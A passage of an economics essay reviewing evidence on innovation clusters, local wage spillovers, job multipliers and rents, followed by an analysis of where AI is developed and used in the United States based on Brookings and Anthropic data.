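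The American Economic Review published Wiebe's comment in its July 2026 issue without a reply from Moretti. Wiebe writes that he emailed Moretti about the event study in July 2023 and got no answer, but that Moretti later refereed the comment for the journal and gave useful feedback. Wiebe advises readers "don't update too much on this paper", meaning they should keep roughly the opinion of clusters they had before reading it.

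### State taxes as a reason to move

In *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) studied what happens to local inventors when a leading inventor moves in. Good inventors tend to move to places that are already doing well, so Murata and Nakajima needed a reason for moving that was unrelated to the destination's prospects. They used state income taxes on high earners.

Their data cover patents from 1977 to 2009 in 716 commuting zones. For each year, they defined top inventors as the 5 per cent with the most patents over the previous ten years. They found 9,178 moves between zones, about three-quarters of them across state lines.

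Murata and Nakajima first estimated how tax differences affected the chance that a top inventor would move from one zone to another. They then multiplied each predicted chance by the number of top inventors in the zone of origin and added up the results for each destination. Suppose New Jersey has 2,000 top inventors, and a tax rise there increases the predicted share who leave for a particular zone in North Carolina from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent. Predicted arrivals in that zone go from one to two, even though nothing in North Carolina has changed. They used these predicted arrivals, which economists call a Bartik instrument after Timothy Bartik, in place of actual arrivals.

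One additional top inventor raised patenting by local inventors by 6 per cent. Some of those local inventors worked for the newcomer's company or had invented something with the newcomer, so they could learn from them as colleagues. Murata and Nakajima therefore looked separately at the 58 per cent of local inventors with neither connection and found that their patenting rose by 4 per cent. This is the closest any of these studies comes to isolating a knowledge spillover in Marshall's sense.

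The average zone's local inventors produced about 86 patents a year, so a gain of 6 per cent is around five patents. That percentage cannot apply everywhere, because one zone received 81 top inventors in a single year, and a 6 per cent rise for each would have multiplied its patents many times over. The estimate is more believable for zones where such arrivals are rare, and most zones received very few or none in a typical year.

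The study also measures the total patents produced by local inventors in a zone, not patents per person, so an increase could partly reflect a larger number of local inventors. The method assumes that taxes in New Jersey affect patenting in North Carolina only by sending top inventors there, but a tax rise might also send company founders or investors, whose money could help local inventors. Murata and Nakajima account for corporate taxes and research tax credits, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

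Their result supports the idea that inventors learn from their neighbours, but it does not restore Moretti's elasticity, because the arrival of one exceptional person is different from a general increase in the size of a cluster. Moretti lists other studies of exceptional people, by Waldinger and by Azoulay and colleagues, among the research that did not find positive spillovers.

### Knowledge that travels inside companies

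If inventors learn from people nearby, they can pass that knowledge on to colleagues elsewhere. Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024), in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, found that 80.7 per cent of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in other clusters. They combined patents with confidential Census Bureau records of individual workplaces, which they call plants, to test whether a cluster's growth helps people hundreds of miles away.

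Two plants in Silicon Valley might do computer research in the same year. One belongs to a company with inventors in Boston, and the other to a company with inventors in Dallas. If other firms in Boston hire more computer scientists, only the first plant has colleagues there who can learn from them. Comparing the two plants controls for anything that affects all computer research in Silicon Valley.

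Giroud and colleagues found that when a plant's connected clusters were 1 per cent larger, its inventors produced 0.021 per cent more patents. The plant's total factor productivity, which measures how much it produces from given amounts of labour and equipment, was 0.012 per cent higher. Plants differ greatly in their connections, so raising a plant's connections from the 25th to the 75th percentile would increase patents per inventor by 8.2 per cent and productivity by 4.7 per cent.

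The company needed inventors in the distant cluster. A factory or office alone brought no benefit, apparently because nobody there could use the local research. The connected plants did not need inventors of their own, but those without any gained only half as much in productivity. Distance made no difference, since the estimates stayed stable when the researchers excluded all connected clusters within 500 miles. Plants also cited a larger share of patents from the clusters to which their company connected them, which suggests that knowledge was moving from those clusters to the plants.

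This design builds on Moretti's, so Wiebe's findings are a reason to check it carefully. But Giroud and colleagues used a new dataset and a different comparison, so the errors in Moretti's code do not necessarily affect their results. Their instrumental-variable estimates, based on the growth of other companies in other places, were 0.023 for patents and 0.014 for productivity, almost the same as the simpler estimates.

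Such links within firms could help a small region benefit from a large cluster without becoming one. A branch plant whose parent company has inventors in Silicon Valley may be better off than an independent local firm of the same size. But the gain goes first to the company, and Giroud and colleagues measure productivity, not what the plant's workers earn.

They also mention more direct evidence of how knowledge passes between firms. Atkin, Chen and Popov used smartphone location data to identify meetings between employees of different Silicon Valley companies, and found that the companies cited each other's patents more often afterwards.

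### How strong the causal case is now

It is reasonable to believe that inventors gain something from working near others in their field. The tax study and the smartphone study both suggest this, and neither depends on Moretti's code. The evidence that cluster size itself raises inventors' output is much weaker than it appeared in 2021. It consists of a correlation among the most prolific inventors, supported by a case study of one city. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of the effect, and planners should not use 0.0676 as one.

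Even if the correlation were entirely causal, it would be a modest reason to build a cluster. Suppose a town has 50 software inventors who each produce one patent a year, and it persuades 50 more to move there. With Wiebe's elasticity of 0.0588, the original 50 would produce about two more patents a year, while the newcomers would add 50. Almost all of the town's gain would come from attracting the newcomers, and most of that gain would be a loss to the places they left.

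## Who else in the region gains

Most workers in a town that attracts 50 software inventors have other jobs, in places such as shops, schools, warehouses and hospitals. Their pay could rise because they work among more educated people, and the newcomers' spending could create local jobs. Moretti published widely cited estimates of both effects, but later researchers have challenged those estimates.

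### Pay in cities with more graduates

In *Estimating the Social Return to Higher Education* (2002; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2004), Moretti compared similar workers in cities with different shares of college graduates. He first used a national survey that interviewed the same young Americans repeatedly, which let him account for differences in ability and for the possibility that some cities reward skill more than others.

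A second problem remained, because a booming city may raise everyone's pay and attract graduates at the same time. To address it, Moretti used census data and two instrumental variables. One was the city's earlier age structure, since a city with many young people gains graduates as older, less-educated workers retire. The other was whether the city had a land-grant college, one of the universities that states founded from the 1860s with gifts of federal land.

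The survey and census estimates are similar. In the census data, when college graduates' share of the workforce rises by one percentage point, pay rises by 1.9 per cent for high-school dropouts, 1.6 per cent for high-school graduates and 0.4 per cent for college graduates. If the share rose from 25 to 30 per cent, a high-school graduate on $40,000 would earn about $3,200 more.

When a region gains graduates, other workers become relatively scarce, so their pay rises even without a knowledge spillover. Graduates' own pay is a better test for spillovers, because new graduates compete with existing ones and should push their pay down. Moretti found that graduates' pay rose slightly, which suggests that something outweighed the competition.

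Ciccone and Peri (2006), in *Identifying Human-Capital Externalities*, showed that the usual way of adding up these gains indicates a spillover even where there is none. Suppose a town has 70 workers without degrees who earn $40,000 each and 30 graduates who earn $80,000 each. A few more graduates arrive. Competition lowers each existing graduate's pay by 1.4 per cent, or $1,120. Workers without degrees become relatively scarcer, which raises their pay by 1.2 per cent, or $480 each. The 70 gain $33,600 in total and the 30 lose the same amount, so the original workers as a group are no better off. But the average percentage change per worker is 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 1.4, or 0.42 per cent, which the usual method would treat as a spillover.

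Ciccone and Peri instead weighted each group by its share of total earnings, which gives zero in this example. They applied the method to American cities between 1970 and 1990, using the age structure and the Black share of the population in 1970 to predict how fast schooling would rise. An extra year of average schooling had almost no effect on pay beyond the effect of scarcity. The usual method gave an effect of about 8 per cent for the same period.

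Ciccone and Peri's objection does not overturn Moretti's result, because he found gains for all three groups, and no weighted average of three gains is zero. They also looked at average years of schooling over two decades, while Moretti looked at the share of graduates, mainly in the 1980s. Firms in educated cities were also buying personal computers in that decade, which could explain the rise in graduates' pay without any spillover. But computers do not explain why dropouts gained most, because workers without the matching skills lose in Beaudry and colleagues' model.

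IZA World of Labor's review of this research, *Do higher levels of education and skills in an area benefit wider society?*, concludes that less-educated workers gain most from a better-educated local workforce, and that science and engineering graduates seem to have an especially strong effect. It also warns that graduates may simply move to places that already pay well. A larger graduate share probably raises the pay of workers without degrees, if only because those workers become scarcer. It is much less certain that they learn from the graduates, or that their pay rises by as much as 1.6 per cent for each percentage-point increase in the graduate share.

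### How much of high local pay is sorting

Card and colleagues, who traced about half of the pay gaps between commuting zones to the workers themselves, made the same calculation for workers with and without a college education. Their elasticities imply the following extra pay in a commuting zone twice as large as another:

| | College-educated workers | Less-educated workers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of average pay | 7.3% | 2.7% |
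| Part due to who works there | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Part due to the place | 3.0% | 1.4% |

The same person therefore earns a little more in a big place, and the gain for less-educated workers is about half that for the college-educated. The gap between the two groups is wider in big cities mainly because the ablest college-educated workers live there. Such differences in ability account for about two-thirds of the pattern, and most of the rest arises because college-educated workers in large places are more likely to hold jobs in high-paying industries.

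Card and colleagues also give a rough check on Moretti's pay estimates. They find that a given worker earned about 0.66 per cent more in places where the share of college-educated workers was one percentage point higher. This is well below Moretti's figures for people without degrees, although Card and colleagues count people who attended college without finishing a degree as college-educated. The figure is a correlation, so other advantages of educated places may account for some of it.

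Natural resources, as well as technology, can raise local pay. Of the ten commuting zones that add most to a worker's earnings, four are San Francisco, San Jose, New York and Arlington, Virginia. The other six, such as Odessa in Texas and Rock Springs in Wyoming, depend on oil, mining or other natural resources, and their workers have only average skills by this measure. In much of Florida, average pay is middling or high, but the places themselves add very little, so the pay must reflect who has moved in.

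A cluster does seem to raise pay within its own industry. Card and colleagues found that when an industry employs 1 per cent more people locally, its workers earn 0.044 per cent more relative to other workers there. An industry twice as large would pay about 3 per cent more. They compared this with a study by Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Moretti, in which very large factory openings raised local manufacturing employment by about 19 per cent and manufacturing wages by 2.7 per cent. Card and colleagues' estimate would predict a wage rise of only 0.8 per cent, though the factory study is imprecise enough to be consistent with the smaller figure.

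### One extra job or five

The gains go beyond pay, because rich newcomers also spend money on local services such as dentists, plumbers and restaurants. In 2010, Moretti estimated how many local jobs follow from this spending. He divided each city's economy into a tradable sector, such as car factories, which sells outside the city, and a non-tradable sector, such as bakeries, which serves residents. Across the whole tradable sector, he estimated that each new job led to 1.59 extra non-tradable jobs.

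The much more famous figure is for technology. Moretti's 2012 book, *The New Geography of Jobs*, estimated five other local jobs for each new high-tech job. His 2010 article gave a similar estimate for high-tech manufacturing, a multiplier of 5.9 counting the original job, as many researchers do. The figures below exclude the original job unless noted.

Van Dijk (2015), in *Local Multipliers In United States Cities*, rebuilt Moretti's method from files Moretti sent him. The calculation covers about 240 metropolitan areas over the 1980s and 1990s.

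The first step is to predict how fast each city's tradable sector should have grown, given its industries. Suppose 60 per cent of a city's tradable jobs are in computer hardware and 40 per cent are in furniture. If hardware jobs grow by 20 per cent nationally and furniture jobs shrink by 10 per cent, the city's predicted growth is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 per cent. Like the Bartik instrument in the tax study of inventors, this prediction does not depend on whether the city has a good mayor or a building boom, which could raise both kinds of employment.

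The second step measures how much faster the non-tradable sector grew where predicted tradable growth was higher. Moretti's elasticity was 0.335, so tradable growth of 1 per cent went with non-tradable growth of about a third of a per cent. Without the instrument the elasticity was 0.554, because the two sectors also rise and fall together for other reasons.

The third step is to convert percentages into jobs. In Moretti's data there were about 4.75 non-tradable jobs for each tradable one. A city with 10,000 tradable jobs would have 47,500 non-tradable jobs. If it added 100 tradable jobs, a rise of 1 per cent, non-tradable jobs would grow by 0.335 per cent, or 159 jobs.

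Van Dijk reproduced Moretti's multiplier of 1.59 exactly but questioned his method. Moretti had treated all services as non-tradable, including New York's banks, whose customers are all over the world. He had also used the 1990 ratio of non-tradable to tradable jobs for both decades, although tradable employment was shrinking and the ratio was lower in 1980. Correcting these points, and leaving out farming and mining, lowered the multiplier to 1.03.

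Another problem was that the national trend used to predict a city's growth included that city's own growth. New York had 9 per cent of all tradable jobs in 1980, so a boom there would raise its own predicted growth. Leaving each city out of its own prediction reduced Moretti's figure to 1.38. With all of van Dijk's changes, including a different weighting of the cities, the multiplier was 0.84. This is good reason to doubt the figure of 1.59, but the two margins of error overlap, so it does not prove that 0.84 is right.

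Van Dijk's own estimates varied widely, although they addressed much the same question and country. An earlier version, *Local Employment Multipliers in U.S. cities*, gave 1.02. The journal version, *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (van Dijk, 2017), gave 1.6 to 1.7, about the same as Moretti. *Robustness of econometrically estimated local multipliers across different methods and data* (van Dijk, 2018) reported a range of 1.17 to 1.93, against 2.6 for Moretti. The 2018 figures appear to include the original job, which would leave between 0.2 and 0.9 extra jobs and put van Dijk's full range of estimates at 0.2 to 1.7.

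### What 100 high-tech jobs would bring

Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, used much more detailed data on industries in every county and followed the effects of new jobs over time.

In their account, new jobs affect a region in four ways. The new employer buys from local suppliers, its workers spend their pay locally, and the larger economy may become more productive. But land and labour also become more expensive, which drives some other employers away. Consultants who use input-output models, which trace purchases from one industry to the next, usually ignore these higher costs. One such model produced a statewide multiplier of 2.7 for the planned Foxconn factory in Wisconsin, counting the original jobs.

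Bartik and Sotherland found between 0.3 and 0.8 extra jobs for each new job in a local labour market, and about 0.9 to 1.0 if the job was in high technology. In places that already had an above-average concentration of high-tech industry, the figure was close to 2. They found no support for an estimate as high as Moretti's.

Two other estimates come from groups that advise governments and businesses. What Works Growth's *Local multipliers* (2019), a British summary of the research, found an average of 0.9 non-tradable jobs for each tradable job and 1.9 for each technology job. The Bay Area Council Economic Institute (2022), which has ties to San Francisco-area businesses, used Moretti's method and found 4.4 for each high-tech job.

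If a region gained 100 high-tech jobs, these estimates would imply:

| Estimate | Other local jobs |
|---|---|
| Moretti's 2012 book | about 500 |
| Bay Area Council Economic Institute | 440 |
| Bartik and Sotherland, region with a strong high-tech cluster | nearly 200 |
| What Works Growth, average for technology jobs | 190 |
| Bartik and Sotherland, average region | 90–100 |

Whether a subsidy appears worthwhile can depend on which figure is used. In an earlier model by Bartik, tax incentives for employers return 44 cents of benefit per dollar of cost if each new job creates half a job more, $1.22 if it creates one and a half more, and $3.98 if it creates five more. A city that relies on the number in Moretti's book could therefore subsidise a factory or laboratory whose benefits never cover the cost.

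The lower rows are more relevant to a lagging place. Bartik and Sotherland found only modest high-tech multipliers in areas where the concentration of high-tech industry was well below average. The high-tech advantage grew quickly once an area was slightly above average, then levelled off. However, multipliers for new jobs in general were somewhat higher where a smaller share of working-age adults had jobs. A new employer may therefore do more good in a depressed region than in a thriving one, but there is less reason to insist that it be a software company.

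### Who fills the extra jobs

Even a large multiplier may do little for a region's existing residents. Some of the extra jobs will go to people who move in, and What Works Growth notes that jobs new to one place may only have moved from another.

In a 2014 conference paper, van Dijk found that workers from other regions took almost all the extra jobs, so local unemployment did not fall. But in a later Oxford discussion paper, van Dijk found that 100 new tradable jobs put 81 current residents and 28 newcomers into non-tradable work. Residents' share was larger where unemployment was high, as one would expect if more people nearby were looking for work. The later estimate is more encouraging, but the results changed so much between the two papers that a planner should not rely heavily on either.

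The level of skill matters too. Moretti reported that a skilled tradable job created 2.52 other jobs and an unskilled one 1.04. Van Dijk's replication lowered these estimates to 1.46 and 0.56, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. He also found that some of Moretti's more detailed figures were about twice as large as they should have been, because Moretti had converted an elasticity into skilled jobs by multiplying by the size of the whole non-tradable sector instead of its skilled part.

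Van Dijk then estimated which kinds of worker got the extra jobs. One unskilled tradable job brought 1.16 unskilled non-tradable jobs, the only statistically significant result of this kind. The estimated effect of a skilled tradable job on unskilled jobs was slightly below zero and very imprecise. His instrument was weak here, with an F-statistic of 7, and the 2017 article found that high-wage tradable workers create more jobs than low-wage ones. So it remains unclear whether hiring engineers does much for local people without degrees, although this is the usual reason for expecting a technology cluster to help them.

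### Fewer office and factory jobs in cities

Autor's findings on cities make the case for shared gains harder still. In the essay on the urban escalator, Autor compared the densest quarter of American commuting zones with the least dense quarter, each holding about a quarter of working-age adults. Between 1980 and 2015, graduates' pay rose by 5 to 6 per cent more in the dense zones than in the others. For workers without a four-year degree, the dense zones lost ground:

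| Education | Change in urban pay relative to non-urban pay, 1980–2015 |
|---|---|
| Some college, no degree | −3 points |
| High-school diploma | −7 points |
| Less than high school | −13 points |

Non-college workers still earned more in cities, but their urban wage premium shrank. In 1980 they earned about 35 per cent more in the densest zones than in the least dense. The premium rose to about 50 per cent in 1990, then fell to 40 per cent in 2000 and 25 per cent in 2015. Part of the fall came from rising pay outside cities, and the rest from falling urban pay, particularly after 2000.

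Autor's explanation is that cities used to offer non-college workers middle-wage jobs that required particular skills. In 1980 they employed large numbers of clerks, secretaries, machine operators and sales staff, who worked alongside engineers, lawyers and executives. Non-college workers in the densest zones were then about 15 percentage points more likely to have such a job than those in the least dense zones, but by 2015 they were slightly less likely.

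Computers and other machines took over much of the routine office and factory work, and imports replaced much of the manufacturing. *Work of the Past, Work of the Future* (Autor, 2019) shows that, among workers with no more than a high-school education, the share employed in middle-skill occupations fell from 43 per cent in 1980 to 29 per cent in 2016. The share in high-skill occupations rose only from 15.4 to 16.8 per cent, and the rest of the shift was into cleaning, food service, security, transport and similar work. Economists call this loss of middle-skill work "job polarisation".

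A clerk who becomes a cleaner earns less because the new job uses general abilities that many people have. Her move also increases competition for cleaning jobs, which lowers pay for existing cleaners, including those in places that never had many offices. Cities could lose the most because they had most of the middle-skill jobs.

Autor admits that this evidence does not prove that polarisation caused the fall in pay. He relies mainly on a comparison of 12 groups of workers, divided by education, sex and race. The groups that moved furthest towards low-paid occupations in cities also had the largest falls in urban pay. Weaker unions, falling minimum wages and firms' use of outside contractors may also have lowered pay, and some of these could have affected cities more than other places.

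Sorting could also explain part of the pattern, because Autor's urban averages would fall if the ablest non-college workers left expensive cities. Card and colleagues cannot settle this, because their data begin in 2010. But their results suggest that Autor's premium of 25 per cent in 2015 overstates what a non-college worker would have gained by moving to a city that year.

The losses were very uneven by race. Between 1980 and 2015, the urban premium for non-college workers fell only slightly among white workers, but by 5 to 7 percentage points among Hispanic workers and 12 to 16 points among Black workers. Even among Black male graduates in cities, the share in middle-paying jobs fell by 7 points relative to similar men outside cities, and the share in low-paying jobs rose by almost 5.

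Autor does not identify the cause. One old explanation for low pay among Black city-dwellers is that they live far from good jobs, but newer evidence counts against it. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2024), in *Re-assessing the Spatial Mismatch Hypothesis*, found that Black workers in large cities work for employers that pay nearly the same average premium as white workers' employers, and that in most of these cities Black workers live closer to jobs than white workers do. The study covers a recent period, so it cannot explain a decline that began decades earlier, but it suggests that better transport to technology parks would not by itself close the gap.

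Young workers may still gain skills by working in large cities. Card and colleagues followed people who were under 26 in 2010 and found that a year's work outside the largest commuting zones raised later pay by about 1.6 per cent, on top of the usual gains with age. A year in one of the ten largest raised it by about 3.3 per cent for people who then worked elsewhere. The study pools young people of all levels of education, so it does not show that less educated workers gain as much from a year in a large city as graduates do.

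### Where rents take the gain

Higher pay in a growing region also attracts newcomers. Their demand for housing raises rents, including for residents whose pay has not risen.

Card and colleagues found that housing costs rise by at least 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the size of a commuting zone. If a household spends a third of its income on housing, its pay must rise by about 0.07 per cent to cover that. But the same increase in size raises pay by only 0.043 per cent for college-educated workers and 0.020 per cent for less-educated ones. So neither group gains enough to cover the higher housing costs, and less-educated workers fall further behind.

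Using different price data, Rebecca Diamond and Moretti estimated that the overall cost of living rises by only about 0.04 per cent. On their figures, the college-educated worker breaks even and the worker without a degree still loses. Card and colleagues suggest that larger places must offer amenities that people are willing to pay for, since otherwise it is hard to see why anyone would stay.

Autor found a similar problem when he compared pay in eight large metropolitan areas in 1980 and 2015, using a separate price index for each. The real pay of non-college workers fell in six areas and rose only in Houston and Atlanta. Before he adjusted for local prices, these workers appeared to have made modest gains in New York, San Francisco and Denver. Graduates still made large gains in all eight areas after the adjustment. The price indexes use the same housing share for everyone, so they understate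 the squeeze on poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income on housing.

Hornbeck and Moretti (2024) studied American cities whose factories had become more productive. Employment and earnings rose there, but higher living costs offset most of the gain for renters, while homeowners kept much more of it. Earnings rose more for less-skilled workers than for skilled workers, partly because skilled workers were more willing to move in from elsewhere and compete for the new jobs. This result is more hopeful than Autor's, but it concerns factories, which employ many people without degrees, and a cluster of software companies may not have the same effect.

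### Why both sets of findings can be true

Moretti and Autor seem to disagree about whether educated cities are good for people without degrees, but the dates explain some of the disagreement. Moretti's pay study draws mainly on the 1980s. In Autor's own figures, the urban premium for non-college workers rose by about 15 percentage points in that decade and fell afterwards.

They also measured different things. Moretti estimated how more graduates affect other people's pay if nothing else changes, whereas Autor measured how pay changed while much else was changing too. Between 1980 and 2015, the share of adults with degrees rose by over 10 percentage points in the densest zones and by about five in the least dense. At Moretti's 1.6 per cent a point, that gap of at least five points should have raised high-school graduates' urban pay by about 8 per cent relative to pay elsewhere. It fell by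 7 points instead, so the other changes would have to have lowered it by roughly 15 points.

So if Moretti's estimate held throughout the period, automation, trade and other changes must have cut these workers' relative pay by about 15 per cent. That is possible, but it is a very large effect. It seems at least as likely that the benefit of having graduates nearby was smaller than Moretti estimated, or that it faded as the jobs in which non-college workers worked beside graduates disappeared.

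The job multiplier is easier to reconcile with Autor's results, because it measures the number of jobs, not their pay. Suppose a town has 1,000 non-college workers, 400 in office or factory jobs at $45,000 and 600 in service jobs at $30,000, for an average of $36,000. A technology company arrives, and its spending creates 100 more service jobs, all filled by local people who had no work. Over the same years, automation moves 200 people from offices and factories into services. The town now has 1,100 non-college workers in jobs, but their average pay has fallen 9 per cent, to about $32,700. The new service jobs are what the multiplier predicts, and most of the fall in pay would have happened without the company.

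In this example the previously unemployed have clearly gained, unless higher rents cancel out their extra income. Their gain therefore depends largely on how easily the region can build houses. A lagging place with empty homes and many people out of work has an advantage over San Francisco, because its residents should get more of the extra jobs and lose less of their pay to landlords. But it usually lacks the high-tech cluster associated with larger multipliers, so it may gain fewer extra jobs.

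## Whether AI is following the earlier pattern

AI companies have so far settled mostly where earlier digital industries did. The people who use AI are more widely spread, so AI development and use need to be measured separately.

### Where companies develop AI

Brookings sorted metropolitan areas into tiers using 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) lists several of them, including local AI patents, graduates in computing, engineering and mathematics, start-ups that make AI products, and job adverts that mention AI skills. Brookings' profiles of each area put every measure on a scale from zero for the weakest area to one for the strongest. If the weakest area had no AI patents and the strongest had 500, an area with 50 would score 0.1. Brookings used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups areas with similar profiles, to form the tiers:

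| Tier | Areas | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 | Far ahead on talent, innovation and adoption |
| Star Hubs | 28 | Strong on all three |
| Emerging Centers | 14 | Strong on two, still developing the other |
| Focused Movers | 29 | Strong on one, with foundations in the other two |
| Nascent Adopters | 79 | Moderate on all three |
| Others | 43 | Behind on several |

The two superstars are San Francisco and San Jose. The Bay Area has 13 per cent of the country's AI job adverts but only about 2 per cent of its people. Brookings found about two-thirds of the adverts in thirty areas. Kalyani and colleagues found similar concentration in the patents behind earlier technologies.

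It is hard to tell whether the industry is spreading. An earlier Brookings study found that the Bay Area and 13 other areas had over half of the country's AI activity. That study counted patents, conference papers, federal contracts and start-ups as well as jobs, so its figure can't be compared with the newer one. Mark Muro, who worked on the 2025 study, told Route Fifty (*Usual cities dominate AI readiness, but more are rising*, 2025) that the Bay Area still dominates the industry but that there is "quite legitimate diffusion".

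Talent, innovation and adoption might raise residents' incomes, but they do not measure them. San Francisco and San Jose were already rich before the current AI industry existed, so their position at the top doesn't show that AI readiness raised incomes there. The tiers also combine building AI with using it. The 79 Nascent Adopters lag on talent and innovation, yet Brookings found notable adoption there. A mayor of one of these cities might conclude that local firms are slow to use AI, when the city mostly lacks researchers and laboratories.

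### Where people use AI

Anthropic publishes figures on Claude use by state. For its September 2025 report it sampled a million conversations, about 208,000 of them American, and calculated an index by dividing each state's share of American use by its share of Americans aged 15 to 64. A score of 1 means that the two shares are equal. Utah scored 3.78, almost level with Washington, D.C., and well ahead of California at 2.13 and New York at 1.58. Massachusetts, which contains one of the main centres of AI research, scored only 1.42.

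Mississippi had the lowest index Brookings reported, 0.21, which means 21 per cent of the expected level. Brookings described this as "0.21 times less than expected", which read literally would mean 79 per cent and makes the gap look much smaller than it is. Washington's score may be too high because many people who work in the city live in Maryland or Virginia. Their conversations could count towards the city while they count towards another state's population.

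Richer states use Claude more. A state with 1 per cent more output per head has a usage index about 1.8 per cent higher, although income explains less than half of the differences between states. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs explains more, nearly two-thirds. The two explanations overlap, because states with many software engineers also tend to be rich.

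Business use of AI appears to follow the location of AI development more closely. The University of South Florida's *2026 E-Insights Report* (2026) ranks metropolitan areas by business use of AI and places San Francisco, Boston and Seattle among the leaders, with smaller areas catching up. San Jose, Austin and Boston lead its companion ranking of firms that expect to adopt AI within six months, based on a Census Bureau survey.

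Lichtenberg (2026), in *America’s new AI map shows something surprising*, reports on a Microsoft county-level study for early 2026 that suggests a more dispersed pattern, with AI extending beyond San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Boston.

### How fast the states are catching up

Between August and November 2025, the Gini coefficient for Claude use across the states fell from 0.37 to 0.32, a large change for three months. Anthropic estimated in January that use per person could be equal across the country in two to five years, which it said was about ten times faster than important technologies spread in the twentieth century.

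The estimate comes from a simple model:

index now = (index three months ago)^β

If β is 1, nothing changes. If it is less than 1, every state moves towards an index of 1, and a smaller β means a faster move. Anthropic's simplest estimate of β was 0.77. It also calculated that 0.99 would match the pace of earlier technologies. The table applies the model to a state that starts with a quarter of the expected use:

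| β | Index after one year | Index after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 (simplest estimate) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.89 (corrected estimate) | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 (earlier technologies) | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The corrected estimate accounts for chance in the sample. Small states contribute only a few hundred conversations, so some will score low in August by chance and higher in November, which looks like catching up even if nobody's habits have changed. Anthropic therefore predicted each state's August score from its mix of occupations, which sampling chance does not affect. The corrected estimate showed slower catching up and was much less certain. One version was only just distinguishable from no catching up, and the other was indistinguishable from it.

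*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published in March with data from February 2026, found that states with lower use were still catching up, but more slowly. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 24 per cent of the sum of all states' use per person, down from 30 per cent the previous August. If use were equal, any five states would account for about 10 per cent. Anthropic now expects equality in five to nine years. The June 2026 edition of its index did not update that forecast.

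Even this slower estimate may be too optimistic, because the index covers only Claude's chat service. Programmers have been moving their work to Claude Code, a tool that carries out longer tasks with little supervision, so much of that work no longer appears in the index. The share of chat use devoted to computing tasks fell by 18 per cent between August and February. If the heaviest users in technology-rich states have left the chat service, those states' scores would fall towards everyone else's even if people in states such as Mississippi were using Claude no more than before.

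Some of the growth also has little to do with work. Personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 per cent of the total between November and February, partly because newer users were asking about sports, products and home maintenance. These uses may be valuable, but they are unlikely to raise regional pay.

Anthropic's figures are also hard to compare with those for earlier technologies. The 50-year figure describes how long jobs connected with a technology take to spread, whereas Anthropic measures how many people use a chatbot, which requires only a phone or a browser. The business internet is a useful guide because its pay gains were associated with demanding projects rather than email and web browsing. The AI equivalent of those projects may be the software that firms build on AI models, but Anthropic's state figures exclude traffic from that software.

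The gap in AI use between countries has not narrowed. The 20 countries with the highest use per person held 48 per cent of the total in February, up from 45 per cent in November. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) quotes Anthropic's warning that the benefits "may concentrate in already-rich regions". That warning depends on heavier users also gaining more, which usage figures alone cannot show.

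### Whether AI needs skilled workers nearby

In Beaudry and colleagues' model, firms bought PCs first where skilled workers were plentiful and cheap. AI could reverse this if it can do part of a lawyer's or an accountant's job, because it should then be worth most to firms where those workers are scarce. If it makes them more productive instead, the regions that gained from the PC will probably gain again.

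In the state figures, AI use is highest where there are many technology workers. This is consistent with the second possibility, but it could also simply reflect programmers using Claude a great deal wherever they live. A test like the one Beaudry and colleagues used for the PC would compare AI use in an insurance office in Boston with use in a similar office in Jackson, Mississippi, and state totals don't allow that comparison.

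Evidence from individual workers suggests that experience still counts. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular users and asked how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. People with at least 15 years' experience gave answers about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. More than a third of all respondents thought a junior colleague had over a 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year.

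These answers have opposite implications for beginners. A tool that can do much of a beginner's work should help beginners more than experts, because it supplies what beginners haven't yet learned, but it also gives employers a reason to hire fewer beginners. The first effect would help regions with few experienced workers, while the second would make it harder for them to train any. The survey can't show which effect is larger, because it records opinions and about 30 per cent of its respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers.

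Anthropic's workforce gives an early example of the second effect. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior posts made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Output per person rose, and hiring managers gave more weight to judgement and autonomy and less to technical expertise. The same employees produced more after they took up new AI tools, so the rise in output is less likely to have come from hiring better people. But Anthropic is an AI company with unusually easy access to the technology, and its hiring could have changed for other reasons.

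People outside such companies report smaller gains. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff said AI cut the time needed for a suitable task by at least three quarters, compared with 26 per cent of American adults who use AI at work. Greater skill with AI might explain the difference, but so might better tools or jobs that suit AI better.

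Anthropic's June report also found that better-paid work involves more effort from both the person and the AI. It sorted work conversations by the usual pay for the task. In the top third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the bottom third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. This fits skill complementarity, at least for now. If AI were replacing highly paid workers, one might expect them to contribute less to these conversations.

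Newer tools may need less from the user, however. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one started from a single request. If people without specialist training can learn to make such requests well, a shortage of skilled workers could matter less than it did for the PC. But Claude Code users may be more skilled to begin with, so the comparison does not show that anyone could do this.

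The effect will also depend on a region's mix of occupations, so two towns with the same number of graduates could fare quite differently. Anthropic's January report considered how jobs would change if workers handed over the tasks that people already bring to Claude. Travel agents' work would become less skilled because they would lose the complicated planning and keep the ticket sales, while property managers' work would become more skilled because they would lose the bookkeeping and keep the contract negotiations.

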